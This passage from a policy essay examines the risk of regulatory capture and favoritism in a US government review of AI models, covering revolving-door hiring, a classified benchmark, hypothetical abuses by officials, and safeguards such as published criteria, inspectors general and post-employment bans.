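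AI companies have also begun to hire security officials, and not only to protect against spies. General Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, about four months after stepping down as director of the NSA, which now runs the classified benchmark. Companies have good reasons to want such people, and a few appointments are no evidence that the NSA favors any company. GAO's count covers defense contractors, and a similar count for AI developers would help show whether such hiring is becoming common.

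The revolving door may also be busier at defense agencies than at civilian regulators. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that 7.7 percent of directors and executives at S&P 500 companies came from government. More came from the military and the Pentagon than from agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which supplied few or none. The Pentagon is far larger, which explains at least some of the difference.

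### Who gains from controlling access

The Just Security essay *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, written soon after the June order, argues that the new review benefits both officials and leading companies. A chokepoint is a place in a network that others must pass through, such as a bank that handles most international payments, and whoever controls it can reward friends and punish enemies.

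The essay explains why companies would accept a voluntary review. Officials gain a say over valuable technology without needing a new law, while the leading companies gain the government's approval and help choose the trusted partners who receive models early. A company confident of its access to the White House may prefer this arrangement to a published law that treats everyone alike. The order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the law firm A&O Shearman promptly advised companies to approach the agencies and position themselves for selection.

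The Center for American Progress emphasizes the opposite danger, that officials could use the review against a company they dislike. It imagines a president blocking one developer's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. It also imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or secretly demanding changes to a model's outputs. These cases are hypothetical, but under the present rules the public might never learn of a real one.

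Events since June give each argument some support. The White House cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30 after technology leaders objected, which is the clearest case of the industry getting what it wanted. Calling this capture would require evidence that the shorter period leaves the public worse off, for instance because officials need more than 30 days to find serious dangers, and nobody has published such evidence.

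Other decisions fit the chokepoint argument less well. The exemption for open-weight models helps challengers, and officials delayed models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If the leading developers had captured the review, they would probably have prevented at least some of these decisions.

The evidence that officials have acted against a disfavored company is stronger. One of the two courts that heard Anthropic's case found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The export order is more ambiguous because officials had a specific security concern, and the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have done something similar.

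Punishing a critic is an abuse of power, but it is capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense only if the industry sought it. It could still lead to capture, because a company that has watched officials punish a rival has a reason to seek their favor, and officials may then come to rely on the companies that cooperate. So far the public record shows more government power over developers than the reverse. The drafts of the framework could change that assessment if they show that a company's edits weakened the review or made it harder for competitors to pass.

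### Which safeguards would help

Published criteria are the best protection against favoritism, because outsiders could check each decision against them. If officials had to explain why an organization qualified as a trusted partner, companies would gain less from courting them. Officials could also publish lists of their meetings with developers and the comments they received, with sensitive details removed. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, which would make officials less dependent on companies for information.

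Judicial review is most useful to a company that officials have excluded. It helps less if officials and developers make a deal that suits both, because neither has a reason to sue. Outsiders can sue for records, as Protect Democracy has done, but may be unable to challenge the deal itself. Courts are also slow by the industry's standards. The export order lasted only 18 days, so a ruling on its legality might well have come after it ended. The Center for American Progress therefore proposes that Congress require disclosure of any restriction on a model and perhaps give itself the power to override it.

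Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies, can examine classified records that a company's competitors cannot see. They could check whether officials applied the benchmark the same way to every developer and publish the conclusion without revealing the test questions. They could also record violations of the employment rules, which the Pentagon's inspector general does not currently count. However, the president can remove inspectors general, which weakens them as a check.

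Congress needs cleared staff to oversee the benchmark. Members can see classified information without clearances, but their aides can't, and few members could evaluate a hacking test without expert help. Cleared staff would be less useful for getting access to the framework, because it appears to be unclassified. Several senators have written to the administration for information about it, and if the administration doesn't provide it, Congress can hold hearings or issue subpoenas.

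GAO describes a rule that bars officials who had certain roles in contracts worth more than $10 million from taking pay from the contractor for one year. This rule probably would not stop an official from assessing a developer's model and then joining the developer, because reviewing a model is not the same as buying one.

Other rules would still bar former officials from ever representing a company before the government on a specific matter in which they were substantially involved, and bar senior officials from lobbying their old agency for at least a year. But former officials can usually advise the company behind the scenes if they do not reveal nonpublic information. That condition is hard to enforce with a classified test, because someone who knows the test could steer a developer toward the right preparations without disclosing any questions.

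Congress could extend the one-year ban to officials who review models. This might discourage some experts from joining the government, which already struggles to match the industry's knowledge. But after a year, much of what an official knew about the tests and competitors' models would be out of date.
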